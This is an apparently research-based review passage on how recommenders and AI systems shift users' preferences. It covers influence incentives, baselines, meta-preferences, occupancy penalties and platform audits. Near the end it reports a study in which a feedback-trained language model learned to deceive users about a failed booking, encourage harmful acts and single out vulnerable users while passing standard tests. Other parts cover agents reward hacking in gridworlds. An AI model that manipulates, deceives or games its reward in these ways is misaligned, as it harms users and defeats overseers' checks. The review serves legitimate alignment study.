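2. The developer deploys slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, to estimate how the population's response changes the loss.
3. The method combines the two estimates and picks the most promising model within a certain distance of the present one. This distance is the radius of the trust region.
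4. The developer deploys that model and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If they agree well enough, the new model becomes the centre of the next trust region. Otherwise the old model stays and the radius shrinks.

After a successful step, the radius grows if the estimated slope of the risk is still steep relative to the radius, and shrinks otherwise. The trust region limits how far the developer can move the model in each step based on local estimates. It does not limit the total distance from the first model, and it restricts changes in the model's parameters, not in the population.

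This suits the method's purpose, which is to lower performative risk, not to prevent steering. Du and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the method will with high probability reach a point where the risk curve is nearly flat. They tested it on credit and income data with simulated responses. When everyone followed the same simple response rule, methods that assumed this rule needed less data. When two groups responded in opposite directions, the trust-region method came closest to a flat point. In those tests, almost all of the risk's slope came from the population's response, so lowering the risk meant almost purely steering the population.

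Carroll and colleagues also describe their safe shifts as a trust region, but theirs stays centred on users' initial or natural preferences. Fixing the centre limits the total shift but brings back the problem of estimating those preferences.

Du and colleagues warn that the trial deployments may affect the people exposed to them even when the method rejects the new model. Their mathematics assumes that the population depends only on the model in use, so restoring the old model would also restore the old population. But on X, switching off the algorithm did not restore people's earlier attitudes. If users respond in that way, a rejected trial can still move the baseline for the next round.

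## Is staying close to the baseline good for the people concerned?

Even a developer who knew exactly how each person's preferences would have developed without the system would have to decide whether to preserve that baseline. A penalty could keep people close to it, and a score based on it would give the system no reason to move them away. But a compulsive gambler who would have kept gambling anyway gains little from a system that leaves the habit alone.

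### When the standard of judgement changes

In a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function evaluates the results. In their 2024 paper, which also examined training horizons, Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the rewards come from a person who can change. The person has a cognitive state c, which includes whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule

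T(s′, c′ | s, c, a)

gives the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state c to s′ and c′. Let r(t; c) be the reward that a person in cognitive state c assigns to what happens at step t. The person need not be in that state at the time. For instance, someone sober can disapprove of what they will want when drunk.

The baseline is an inaction policy π₀, under which the system does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes how their cognitive state is likely to develop:

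P(c₀, c₁, … | π) ≠ P(c₀, c₁, … | π₀).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so it covers more than the instrumental control incentives that path-specific objectives remove.

Bob, the man whom a system could turn into a believer in conspiracy theories, shows why the choice of objective is difficult. The original Bob assigns 10 to being left alone and −100 to a conspiracy theory, while Bob the believer assigns −100 and 100. Leaving him alone returns him to his original state. If he starts as a non-believer, the totals over three steps are:

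| Policy | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by Bob the believer | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Whichever of the two views Bob holds, he wants it to prevail even at times when he holds the other. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by every standard the person could come to have.

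Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same paper has a second example with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and reading bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she assigns 10 to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to being nudged. Many people who would side with the original Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though others would find that paternalistic.

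The two cases have identical states, rewards and probabilities, so no objective calculated only from these can treat them differently. A penalty on the distance from the baseline can't either, since Diana moves exactly as far as Bob. A fuller description of the two situations might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could include everything relevant for a system that has to deal with many kinds of influence.

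### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation should count. Besides Bob, they test the objectives on the "writer's curse", a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue this ambition on his own. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he is living as a poet he will hate it and rate every step −10.

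| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Best policy for Bob, initially a non-believer | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, but stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural-shift reward | The one the person would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
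| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next result only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

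Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time come closest to optimizing real-time reward. This objective compares scores from different versions of a person, which can lead to odd results. Suppose one version gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and the other gives 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone, but the system does best by turning the first into the second, because the second gives both options higher scores.

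Optimizing final reward is like training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading its answers. This objective doesn't depend on what people thought beforehand, so it gives the system the most freedom to influence them. Privileged reward requires the designer to decide which of a person's possible preferences are right, a decision that developers who use a baseline usually hope to avoid.

### Holding people to their initial preferences

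The initial-reward objective is

Σₜ r(t; c₀).

The motive for evaluating a system by people's initial preferences is that it should then have no reason to change those preferences, because a change can't alter the standard of evaluation. The frozen preference model follows this idea, and the 2022 penalty on recommenders used initial preferences as one of its two safe shifts.

The result depends on what Bob believes at the start. If he is already a believer, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives a reward of 300, and leaving him alone gives −300. The system therefore keeps showing them, and would convert him again if he lost his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regularly asking Bob for his current preferences may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a believer, he will keep asking for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues describe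 a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought.

Lock-in can also involve active interference, as with the agent that took the sushi off the conveyor belt. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first cares only about the score and delivering plates. Handling onions would make the player fonder of them, so the robot has a reason to keep the player away from onions, even when picking one up would raise the score.

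Derek's case shows the opposite failure, in which serving a person's initial preferences pushes the person away from them. The system gains from Derek being a poet, and his dislike of poetry is a side effect of living as one. So a path-specific objective that treated his preferences as delicate would lead to the same policy. The 2022 penalty would even add a bonus, because Derek's life as a poet is worth more under his initial preferences than under his present ones, which makes the measured "distance" negative.

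Lock-in could affect whole populations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model users whose personal assistants act on a stored picture of their values. Without the model's terms for friends' influence and random exploration, the user's values V and the assistant's picture M change at each step by

ΔV = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

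ΔM = λ(V − M).

E stands for the values that suit present circumstances, α for the strength of the assistant's pull, w for how fast people learn from experience, and λ for how fast the assistant updates its picture. If E moves at a steady speed v, these equations imply that people's values eventually trail it by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

When α and λ are equal, the assistant doubles the lag. When the assistant updates ten times more slowly than in that case, the lag is eleven times what it would be without an assistant. If the picture stays fixed at the user's initial values, the lag grows forever. Users may not notice, because in this model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if both are out of touch with their surroundings.

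Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. But they assume in their model that an assistant that keeps following someone's old values also pulls the person back towards those values, and that one set of values best suits the circumstances. They acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be morally necessary.

### Following the natural shift

The natural-shift objective uses the preferences a person would have had at each step without the system:

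Σₜ Σ_c P(cₜ = c | π₀) r(t; c).

It is meant to prevent lock-in. If Bob starts out believing conspiracy theories but would lose interest if left alone, the system stops gaining from them once he would have lost interest.

This objective still leads the system to make Derek a poet. Without the system, he would never have tried poetry or learned that he hates it, so the system is still scored by his untested ambition. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem with clickbait. Users who have seen only ordinary news still trust the site and would click on clickbait. A recommender scored by their preferences therefore shows clickbait at every step, even after its real users have become disillusioned.

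People whom the system never influenced can judge it independently, but they lack the experience of living with its choices. This is a serious objection to scoring on a reference population when the aim is to serve people well. It matters for a recommender, which is scored on that population's judgment of what is worth watching, but hardly matters for a turnout forecast, which is scored on how many of them would vote.

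What would happen without intervention may also be bad. Kanwal and Tran, who proposed a budget for shifts in preferences, say that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but not enough when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that preserving a person's agency may require intervention in such cases.

### Allowing no influence at all

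Because neither of these objectives prevents all influence, Carroll and colleagues also consider a direct ban. The system maximizes real-time reward,

Σₜ r(t; cₜ),

but may use only policies for which

P(c₀, c₁, … | π) = P(c₀, c₁, … | π₀).

Requiring a system to stay close to the baseline works for Bob and Derek, and it stops the recommender from showing clickbait. But inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. The requirement rules out Diana's trainer, and would also rule out tutors and therapists.

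Staying close to the baseline could even preserve people's belief in conspiracy theories. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's deeply held belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A system that had to let beliefs follow their natural course could not have held those conversations.

### Changes that every version of a person accepts

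Unambiguous desirability permits influence if no version of the person objects. Let V_c(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, as judged throughout by someone in cognitive state c. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

V_c(π) ≥ V_c(π₀) for every c the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest.

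Carroll and colleagues relate this to a debate about nudges. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the person who makes the judgment, as happens with Bob. He suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's condition to policies with many steps.

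The condition can allow a system to influence people in useful ways. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers the career they chose, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The condition therefore allows the system to encourage either choice.

When the versions of a person disagree more, inaction is often the only option that meets the criterion. Each conspiracy theory the system shows Bob lowers its score by 110 points in the original Bob's judgement, so it is never allowed to show him one. The energetic Diana can't overrule the tired Diana either. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

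What the criterion permits also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Bob's platform already shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and the developer takes this as the default. Then the only policy that meets the criterion is to keep showing them, because Bob, as a believer, would object to any step without one. Changing the baseline, with the same people and rewards, turns a ban on conspiracy theories into a requirement to show them.

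Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that people feel better off. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims to. He aims for two, drinks one, and rates his situation at −1. If a system frightens him about dehydration, he aims for three and drinks two, the amount he originally wanted. Frightening him passes the test and is the policy the criterion selects. But Charlie now rates his situation at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. The result of the test depends on how each version of Charlie judges the policy, not on which version he will have to live as. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

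### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticize both the penalty on unnatural shifts and path-specific objectives for ignoring whether users welcome a change. A causal analysis can show that a recommender changed someone's taste, but whether the change was welcome, they argue, depends on the person's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that kept this person's taste at its baseline would deny them something they want.

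People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this having preference-change preferences. A person might be glad to acquire a taste through practice but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages, which would leave them unable to understand why they have it.

Meta-preferences could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Diana may wish she were someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues accept that their framework can't represent such wishes directly. Its reward functions evaluate what the system does, but not a change from one reward function to another.

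Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

They admit that a recommender might respond by changing people's meta-preferences. They consider these more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could change them. More recent experiments give some reason for concern. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short, natural conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in the intended direction, and that the shift persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models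 temporarily shifts people's priorities towards more personal concerns. People often judge their own desires by their moral values, though these are not the same as meta-preferences.

If meta-preferences can change too, a developer needs a baseline for them as well, which raises the original problem again. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues summarize, gave a partial answer. He argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that meta-preferences can still serve as a standard unless they change too. His argument seems more plausible for a music recommender than for a chatbot with which people discuss how to live.

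Meta-preferences are also hard to elicit. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people construct many preferences while answering questions about them. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Asking for consent to a change may therefore influence the answer. A recommender also has to predict the change before it can ask, which raises the same estimation problem as the penalties. And if a user's outlook shifts over a thousand posts, the user would learn very little from being asked about each one.

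Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses transformative choices, where people cannot work out by themselves, even in principle, which option has the highest expected value. He argues that AI can't work this out for them either. A system could describe a poet's life to Derek, but on this view he still couldn't choose by rational calculation.

Even a sincere and stable meta-preference doesn't settle every case. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, a person who loves television and vaguely wishes they read more has not clearly asked a recommender to change their habits. The objection shows that a causal baseline leaves out something important, but a developer who adds meta-preferences still has to decide how much weight to give them.

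### Judging how a change came about

Much of the recent work judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A rule that only limits distance from a baseline can allow illegitimate changes and block legitimate ones, because it ignores how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point using data on people whose moral judgements shift over time. A developer deciding whether to follow such a shift has to understand what caused it.

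*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, turns the distinction into criteria for classifying conversations. A conversation counts as value distortion only if the user connects their regret or discomfort to something the AI said or did, for instance by feeling "talked into" a moral position. A new view that fits the user's deeper commitments is a sign of legitimate development. These criteria avoid blaming the AI for every change of mind, but they miss the most successful manipulation, because people who are content with their new beliefs, like Bob, don't report regret.

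Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that personal AI advisers reason with users. An adviser would point out discrepancies between users' stated values, the values they aspire to and their behavior, and users would take part in the deliberation and the decision. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) similarly uses joint philosophical inquiry as a model for AI that preserves people's autonomy. Both proposals would allow an adviser to help Diana or Derek reconsider what they want. How to train for this is less clear, because a conversation with a persuasive chatbot can also feel like shared reasoning.

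### The case for a cautious baseline

Developers can use a baseline without believing it is ideal. A company that uses a path-specific objective to remove the incentive to change people's political beliefs doesn't have to rank those beliefs. If the company instead decided which changes in its users' politics were improvements and trained a recommender to cause them, many people would find that more worrying than a recommender that occasionally misses a chance to help.

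Some users want this restraint. In a survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. The other 82% did not necessarily want such influence. For those who opposed it, respecting their preferences about how their preferences change would mean staying close to a no-influence baseline, at least on contested questions.

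A developer can also use the baseline as a warning signal instead of a training objective, by measuring how far people differ from it and having someone investigate large differences. The signal would flag both Bob and Diana, and a reviewer could then consider facts that the measurement doesn't capture. It would also flag a system that had made Derek a poet or was keeping Bob a believer, because neither would have happened without the system. It would miss the gambler's problem, because the gambler would have kept gambling anyway, so the developer would also need other measures of harm.

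Unambiguous desirability can serve a similar purpose before deployment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build a system if no action passes this test. They doubt that any objective will be right for every case, but note that people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. Kanwal and Tran would make the requirements stricter for systems with more influence. On that view, a system whose influence is small and brief may need no model of changing preferences, while one that people talk to every day for years would need strong guarantees.

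## Do these objectives hold up under strong optimization and in real systems?

A training objective may not measure quite what the developer meant, and a system that optimizes it hard may find differences that a weak learner might miss. For instance, the system might exploit errors in its model of users, change something the penalty doesn't measure, or spread a change over many small steps.

### Errors in the user model

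Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, describe a case where a penalty has no effect at all. They model a platform that never recommends harmful content itself. Users sometimes ignore its recommendations and choose something elsewhere, and a share h of those choices is harmful. The recommender maximizes

P(click) − λ · (1 − P(click)) · h.

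If the recommender treats users' tastes as fixed, h is constant. A user who clicks on a recommendation isn't looking elsewhere, so the recommendations that get the most clicks also cause the least harm. Maximizing clicks is then the best policy for any λ.

The result changes if people's tastes move towards what they watch. Suppose users click on film A 60% of the time and on film B 50% of the time, and h is 10%. A recommender that treats tastes as fixed gives A a score of 0.6 − 0.04λ and B a score of 0.5 − 0.05λ, so it ranks A above B for every weight λ. But if A is violent and raises h to 40%, its true score is 0.6 − 0.16λ, and B is better whenever λ is above about 0.91. The recommender would still rank A first, so a developer who noticed the harm and raised λ would see no change in the recommendations.

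Chee and colleagues tested recommenders that account for changing tastes. They used real people's film ratings, and identified harmful films from parental guidance. These recommenders did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. But the users' later behaviour was simulated, and it followed the same rule that the recommenders assumed.

The 2022 penalty study instead used a user model learned from data. That model overestimated the total score of a recommender trained without a penalty. Nearly all of the error was in the score for natural preferences, the ones users would have developed under random recommendations. Judged by those preferences, the model estimated the recommendations' value at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. Its estimate for current engagement was 6.49, close to the true value of 6.40. A platform can check engagement estimates against clicks,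 but it has no record of what its users would have liked in other circumstances.

The penalized recommender showed no sign of exploiting this weakness. The model estimated the recommender's total score at 15.15, slightly below the true 15.52. But the recommender could choose among only six kinds of slate over ten steps, which gave it little opportunity to find errors.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network false information about how decisive users are in different parts of the circle of tastes. The network's estimates of users' next preferences remained close to those of an ideal observer who knows exactly how preferences change. Larger errors in the choice model worsened both these estimates and the network's predictions of users' choices. Because platforms observe those choices, they could use poor predictions as a sign that the choice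 model is wrong.

This is encouraging, but the error was mild. The false choice model still assumed, correctly, that users pick items according to their tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can lead to the same choices, in which case accurate predictions of choices would not reveal that the estimated preferences were wrong. They also used the false choice model only to estimate preferences, not to train a penalized recommender, so the study does not show how far such a recommender would have shifted its users' preferences.

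### Changes that the penalty does not measure

A penalty can also fail when every estimate is correct. Suppose the turnout forecaster publishes separate forecasts for two districts of equal size, each of which responds to forecasts as the whole country did. The penalty applies to national turnout and has unlimited weight. A single national forecast would have to be 41.7%, which keeps turnout at 50%. With two forecasts, the forecaster does best by publishing 83.3% in one district and 0% in the other, which lowers the performative risk from 0.257 to 0.222. The penalty is zero because national turnout is still 50%, even though turnout is 75% in the first district and 25% in the second.

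A heavier penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty is already zero. Measuring turnout in each district would prevent it, unless the forecaster can also address groups within a district separately, just as a recommender can address each user separately.

The distance may also leave out aspects of a person. Carroll and colleagues, who measure only tastes for content, note that real users' preferences may depend on their beliefs about the world, and that momentary preferences are weak evidence of long-term ones. A recommender could keep someone's tastes close to the baseline and still leave them misinformed or unable to stop scrolling.

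A different problem is that small steps can add up. With a baseline that moves after each deployment, the turnout forecaster drifted to 100% without ever making a large change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) shows experimentally that something similar can happen within training. The paper's safeguard screens an agent's new experiences before the agent learns from them. It trains two copies of the agent for some steps, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable. If the experience would lower the score, the agent discards it.

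One variant compared the agent only before and after a single training step, and it did not reliably prevent reward hacking. One step hardly changes what the agent does, so the two scores are almost the same. By the time the agent's behaviour does change, its estimate of what is valuable has changed too, so the new behaviour gets a high score. A check on small updates therefore needs to look several steps ahead and hold the standard of judgement fixed.

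### Similar actions, different effects

Developers of language models commonly use a penalty that appears to solve several of these problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and penalize it for answers the original model would have been unlikely to give. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It requires no model of users or estimate of their preferences.

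However, two systems can behave almost the same way and have very different effects. Suppose a certain remark permanently makes a user distrust newspapers. The original assistant makes the remark in 0.1% of conversations, and the newly trained one in 2%. In any single conversation, the two almost always behave the same way. After 100 conversations each, about 10% of the original assistant's users distrust newspapers, compared with 87% of the new assistant's.

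Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the difference in occupancy measures instead. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)],

where γ is the discount factor and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It is the share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, with early steps counting more than late ones. If the state includes whether the user distrusts newspapers and γ is 0.99, the original assistant spends 9% of its discounted time with users who do, and the new one 66%.

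An occupancy penalty has the same form as a penalty on the induced shift, with the distribution of states in place of D(θ) and the reference policy supplying the baseline. The occupancy penalty therefore also depends on the choice of baseline, and it will not penalize changes in users' beliefs if the developer leaves those beliefs out of the state.

### What the theory guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues study agents that optimize a proxy, a reward that only approximates what the designer wants. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations the reference policy encounters. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally, but not once self-driving cars learn to block a motorway's on-ramps. Blocking the ramps keeps traffic on the motorway fast while everyone else waits.

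Let G be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and G̃ the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) · [G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. This is another measure of how much distributions differ, and it rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy often visits states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

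Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4, the lower limit is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can provide such a limit.

The guarantee depends on r, which a developer who can't measure the true reward can't measure directly. It also covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes encounters. Within those limits, it specifies how much deviation is safe for a given quality of proxy, which the penalties on preference shifts don't do.

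### The experiments

Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They compared penalties in five environments. The table shows the true reward for the best version of each penalty (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

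| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not tested |

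The difference between the two penalties is clearest in the glucose environment, where the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the penalty on occupancy gave 86% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

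In the pandemic environment, it achieved only about a fifth of that improvement. The results also somewhat overstate every penalty's performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer can't choose the weight this way. In their experiments, however, occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, so a poor choice would matter less.

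The two penalties are equivalent for language models trained on single answers, because an answer has no effect on the next prompt there. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to diverge once developers trained models over whole conversations or with tools, as some now do. Even a model trained on single answers will have many returning users, and the equivalence does not cover how its earlier answers affected them.

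### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty has to separate good changes from bad ones by their distance from the reference policy. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether it can do this in four gridworlds. In each one, they trained three agents: a reference agent that learned in a safe version of the environment, one trained on the true reward, and one that exploited a flaw in the observed reward. They scored each agent by its observed reward minus λ times its distance from the reference agent, and checked whether any λ would rank the agent trained on the true reward first.

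Let the observed rewards of the reference, intended and exploiting agents be J_R, J_I and J_E, and let the distances of the last two from the reference be D_I and D_E. If the exploiting agent is farther away than the intended one, λ has to satisfy

(J_E − J_I)/(D_E − D_I) < λ < (J_I − J_R)/D_I.

If λ is below this range, the exploit scores highest. If λ is above it, the penalty outweighs the intended improvement and the reference agent scores highest. Suppose the reference agent, the intended agent and the exploit earn rewards of 10, 14 and 30, and the intended agent is at a distance of 2. If the exploit is at a distance of 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 works. If the exploit is at a distance of 5, no λ works, because it would have to be both above 5.3 and below 2.

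The table shows the percentage of ten training runs for which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues used two rules for choosing actions from an agent's value estimates. A "soft" agent chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value, and a "greedy" agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that it acts randomly 5% of the time.

| Agent and measure of distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
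|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, root of χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, root of χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. Rocks and Diamonds had none in any combination. In that environment, the agent should collect diamonds, which add 1 point each per step, and avoid rocks, which subtract 1 point. A switch changes the observed reward for a rock to 10, so the exploit earns far more than the intended behaviour. A penalty heavy enough to make the exploit unattractive also removes any reason to improve on the reference. Even where suitable weights existed, they could differ between runs, so a developer might not find one that works for all of them.

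These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who found a large improvement in a version of the same tomato-watering environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with the penalty and checked whether they did better than the reference policy, while Opryshko and colleagues only compared three finished agents, none trained with the penalty. Penalized training could have found a fourth policy that was better than the reference but not as good as the intended one. The two groups also used different reference policies and different flaws in the reward. Together, the results suggest that an occupancy penalty can make modest improvements safe but often rules out large ones.

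Opryshko and colleagues' safeguard needs no reference policy. It matched training on the true reward in the four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks, where it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. However, it needs initial data without exploits, and it fails if the agent's estimate of what is valuable already favours the exploit. In Tomato Watering, where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, it worked only with a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes. Applied to recommenders, the method would need a simulation that tracks what users really think, which would again be subject to user-model error.

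### Measuring influence on a real platform

The experiments so far have involved simulated people or no people. There is good evidence about how much influence real platforms have, but not about whether these objectives would reduce it.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) made the most direct measurement in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that rearranges search results before they appear. For each search, it randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap some of the top results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, and early users gave no sign of noticing the changes. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed, almost all of them on Google.

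The top result normally received 43% of clicks, but only 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half of its traffic. The effect was largest for the roughly 3% of searches where Google displays a shopping box. In those searches, the lower position, advertisements and shopping box together reduced clicks on the top result by 66%.

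The participants were people the researchers knew they could trust, so they may not be typical. But the European Commission had used data from the United Kingdom in its antitrust case over Google Shopping and found an effect of similar size for a two-place move.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of these orderings are close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, new clicks would confirm its ranking, even if it had started with the second-best result at the top. There were signs that Google's own order reflected relevance better than the others. For example, Google's top result received more clicks in first place than other results did when placed there.

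The experiment also shows how a choice model can go wrong. The model in the 2022 penalty study accounts for how common each kind of content is in a slate but not for where it appears. A platform that fitted such a model to data from a ranked list would attribute some of the effect of position to users' tastes and then penalize shifts in the wrong quantity.

### What an auditor could check

Performative power is the largest average change a firm could cause by any action, so the effect of any single action gives a lower limit. For clicks on the top result, the two-place move implies that Google's power over these users is at least 0.27. An auditor can establish such a limit without having access to the algorithm or knowing what the company is trying to maximize.

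Hardt and colleagues describe another method that doesn't require changing what people see. When a platform gives two items almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one appears first. Comparing the items in such pairs shows how much position alone matters. An auditor can also use position effects measured in other studies.

To apply these figures to a market, an auditor has to know how much traffic they affect. In their example of a price-comparison site, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, that 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results, and that the effect on those visits is four fifths of 66%. They multiply these figures to get the estimate of 30%. An auditor could do the same for another search engine, or for Google after a court has ordered changes.

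Such an audit can't show that a company has little power, because an untested action might have a larger effect than the few the auditor tested. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the company's training rewards steering, since a system can influence people without gaining from it. To find out whether it does, an auditor would need to see how the company trains and selects its models.

The search experiment is also unsuited to measuring lasting changes, because its analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect what a person does in later searches. This assumption is reasonable for clicks, but a penalty on preference shifts is meant to prevent the kind of lasting effect that the assumption excludes. Testing whether such a penalty works would require assigning people to different versions of a system for weeks or months and measuring their opinions or tastes,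 as in the experiment on X's feed.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

Language models give developers a new reason to care about these problems, because users' reactions are free training data. To examine what could go wrong, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users who gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the feedback stopped improving.

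Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users in a therapy-style chat wanted to do something destructive and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed without the user's knowledge, it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

In a second version of the therapy chat, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details about their character and harmfully encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

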